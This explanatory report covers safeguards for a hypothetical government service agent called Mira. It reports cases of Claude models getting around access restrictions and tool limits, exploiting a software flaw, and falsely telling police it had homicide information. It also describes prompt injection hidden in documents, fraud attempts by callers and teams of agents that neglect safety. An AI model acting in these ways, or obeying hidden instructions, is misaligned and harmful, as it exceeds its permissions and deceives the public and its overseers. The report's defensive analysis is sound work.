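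The best safeguard is to enforce eligibility rules in ordinary software that the agent can't override. If a man must earn a minimum salary to sponsor his wife, ICP's own program can check his salary record and refuse the application, whatever Mira has sent. This works almost every time if the rule is exact and the record is right. It doesn't help with rules that need judgement, and it can't correct an outdated salary figure.

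Fixed rules also don't help the agent finish the permitted part of the work. On tasks where Banerjee and colleagues set explicit prohibitions, agents respected them in 91.2 per cent of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8 per cent. The researchers counted a forbidden action as a failure even if the software had blocked it, so a fixed rule prevented the harm in some of the 8.8 per cent of trials counted as violations.

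### Working around a restriction

An agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way around it instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models doing this on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In some cases Claude bypassed a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others it used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.

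Claude also submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. One model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, although it had none, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact. They came from testing and internal work rather than a public service, and they don't show how often an agent like Mira would behave this way. But Mira could fail in a similar way. If ICP's system refused a renewal because a document was missing, Mira might submit the request as a new application, which would get past the error but start the wrong procedure.

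The natural safeguard is to limit Mira's permissions. ICP could allow it only to open a renewal, attach a document and check the status for one named person. Mira could then file a new application only if the user had asked for one. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports a blunter restriction: Anthropic cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. That would be harder to do with Mira, which has to reach live government systems to be useful.

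### Instructions hidden in documents

Mira may have to read documents written by strangers, such as a foreign birth certificate or an employer's letter. Someone could hide instructions in one of them to do something the user never asked for. A language model receives the user's request and the document's text in much the same form, so it can mistake the hidden instructions for the user's.

Limited permissions help here too. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) tested such attacks on agents that handled tasks like email and banking. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o more than half the time, though newer models resist these attacks better. The success rate fell below a tenth when GPT-4o first had to choose the tools it needed for the task and lost access to the rest. This defence fails when the attack needs only the tools that the task itself requires,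 so an agent with permission to change a delivery address can still be made to send a passport to the wrong one.

People can also mislead an agent directly. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents with simulated callers who are fraudsters, so the right response may be to refuse or to pass the case to someone else. An agent trained mainly to complete requests could be bad at this. For Mira, a strict identity check before any change of address or phone number would be a better defence than the model's judgement of who sounds honest.

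### When several agents share the work

If Mira passes requests to separate agents at the ministries, each agent may assume that another has checked the result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking one agent, and separately a team of nine, to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No solution could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

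With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. The gap was only about 1 point with one less capable model and about 5 points with another. On a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Good results from a single agent therefore don't show how a team of the same agents will perform.

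The teams did worse largely because their members kept to their own parts of the work. They were less likely to test the whole system, to notice the harm, or to fix it once they had noticed it. On the sepsis job, these three differences accounted for 84 per cent of the gap.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part, worked much better. The most reliable arrangement, which added a written safety specification, brought the teams back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis job, and close to it on the recommender with four of the five models.

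Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents wrote software instead of serving the public, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Mira, but the remedy probably does. If Mira, an ICP agent and a payment agent each handled part of a renewal, one of them would need the authority to compare the finished permit with the family's original request and stop the case if the two didn't match.

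### What people can catch

Only the user can recognise some mistakes. Sierra found that many models took the right actions and then took extra ones without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute for a customer who needed a replacement card. A confirmation screen that listed every action would let the customer remove the dispute.

People tend to stop reading confirmation screens if they see too many. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts, though often for good reasons. Mira's users have less training than doctors, so the government should save confirmations for steps that matter and show what has changed since last time. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) similarly examines how to give difficult requests more clarification and safeguards than routine ones.

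Making actions reversible limits the damage from mistakes that the user misses. Mira could hold a completed application for an hour before sending it to ICP, and a payment system can refund a fee that it took twice. But someone has to notice the mistake first. In the case of the doubled purchase, an automatic comparison of payments with orders would probably have found it the same day. Other harm is hard to undo. For example, if Mira cancelled a permit by mistake and the holder missed a flight, restoring the permit wouldn't make up for the missed flight.

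Staff review can catch errors that the user and the software both miss, but it is less reliable than it sounds. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to provide that oversight. Reviewers tend to defer to the software, or overrule it when it is right. An official who approves hundreds of correct renewals a day is likely to approve an incorrect one as well.

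Checking a random sample of finished cases is more realistic, if the sample is large enough. Suppose Mira gets one renewal in a hundred wrong. An official who carefully checks 100 cases has a 37 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. With 300 cases, that chance drops to 5 per cent. Finding a mistake shows only that there is a problem, and ICP still has to find the other families it affects.
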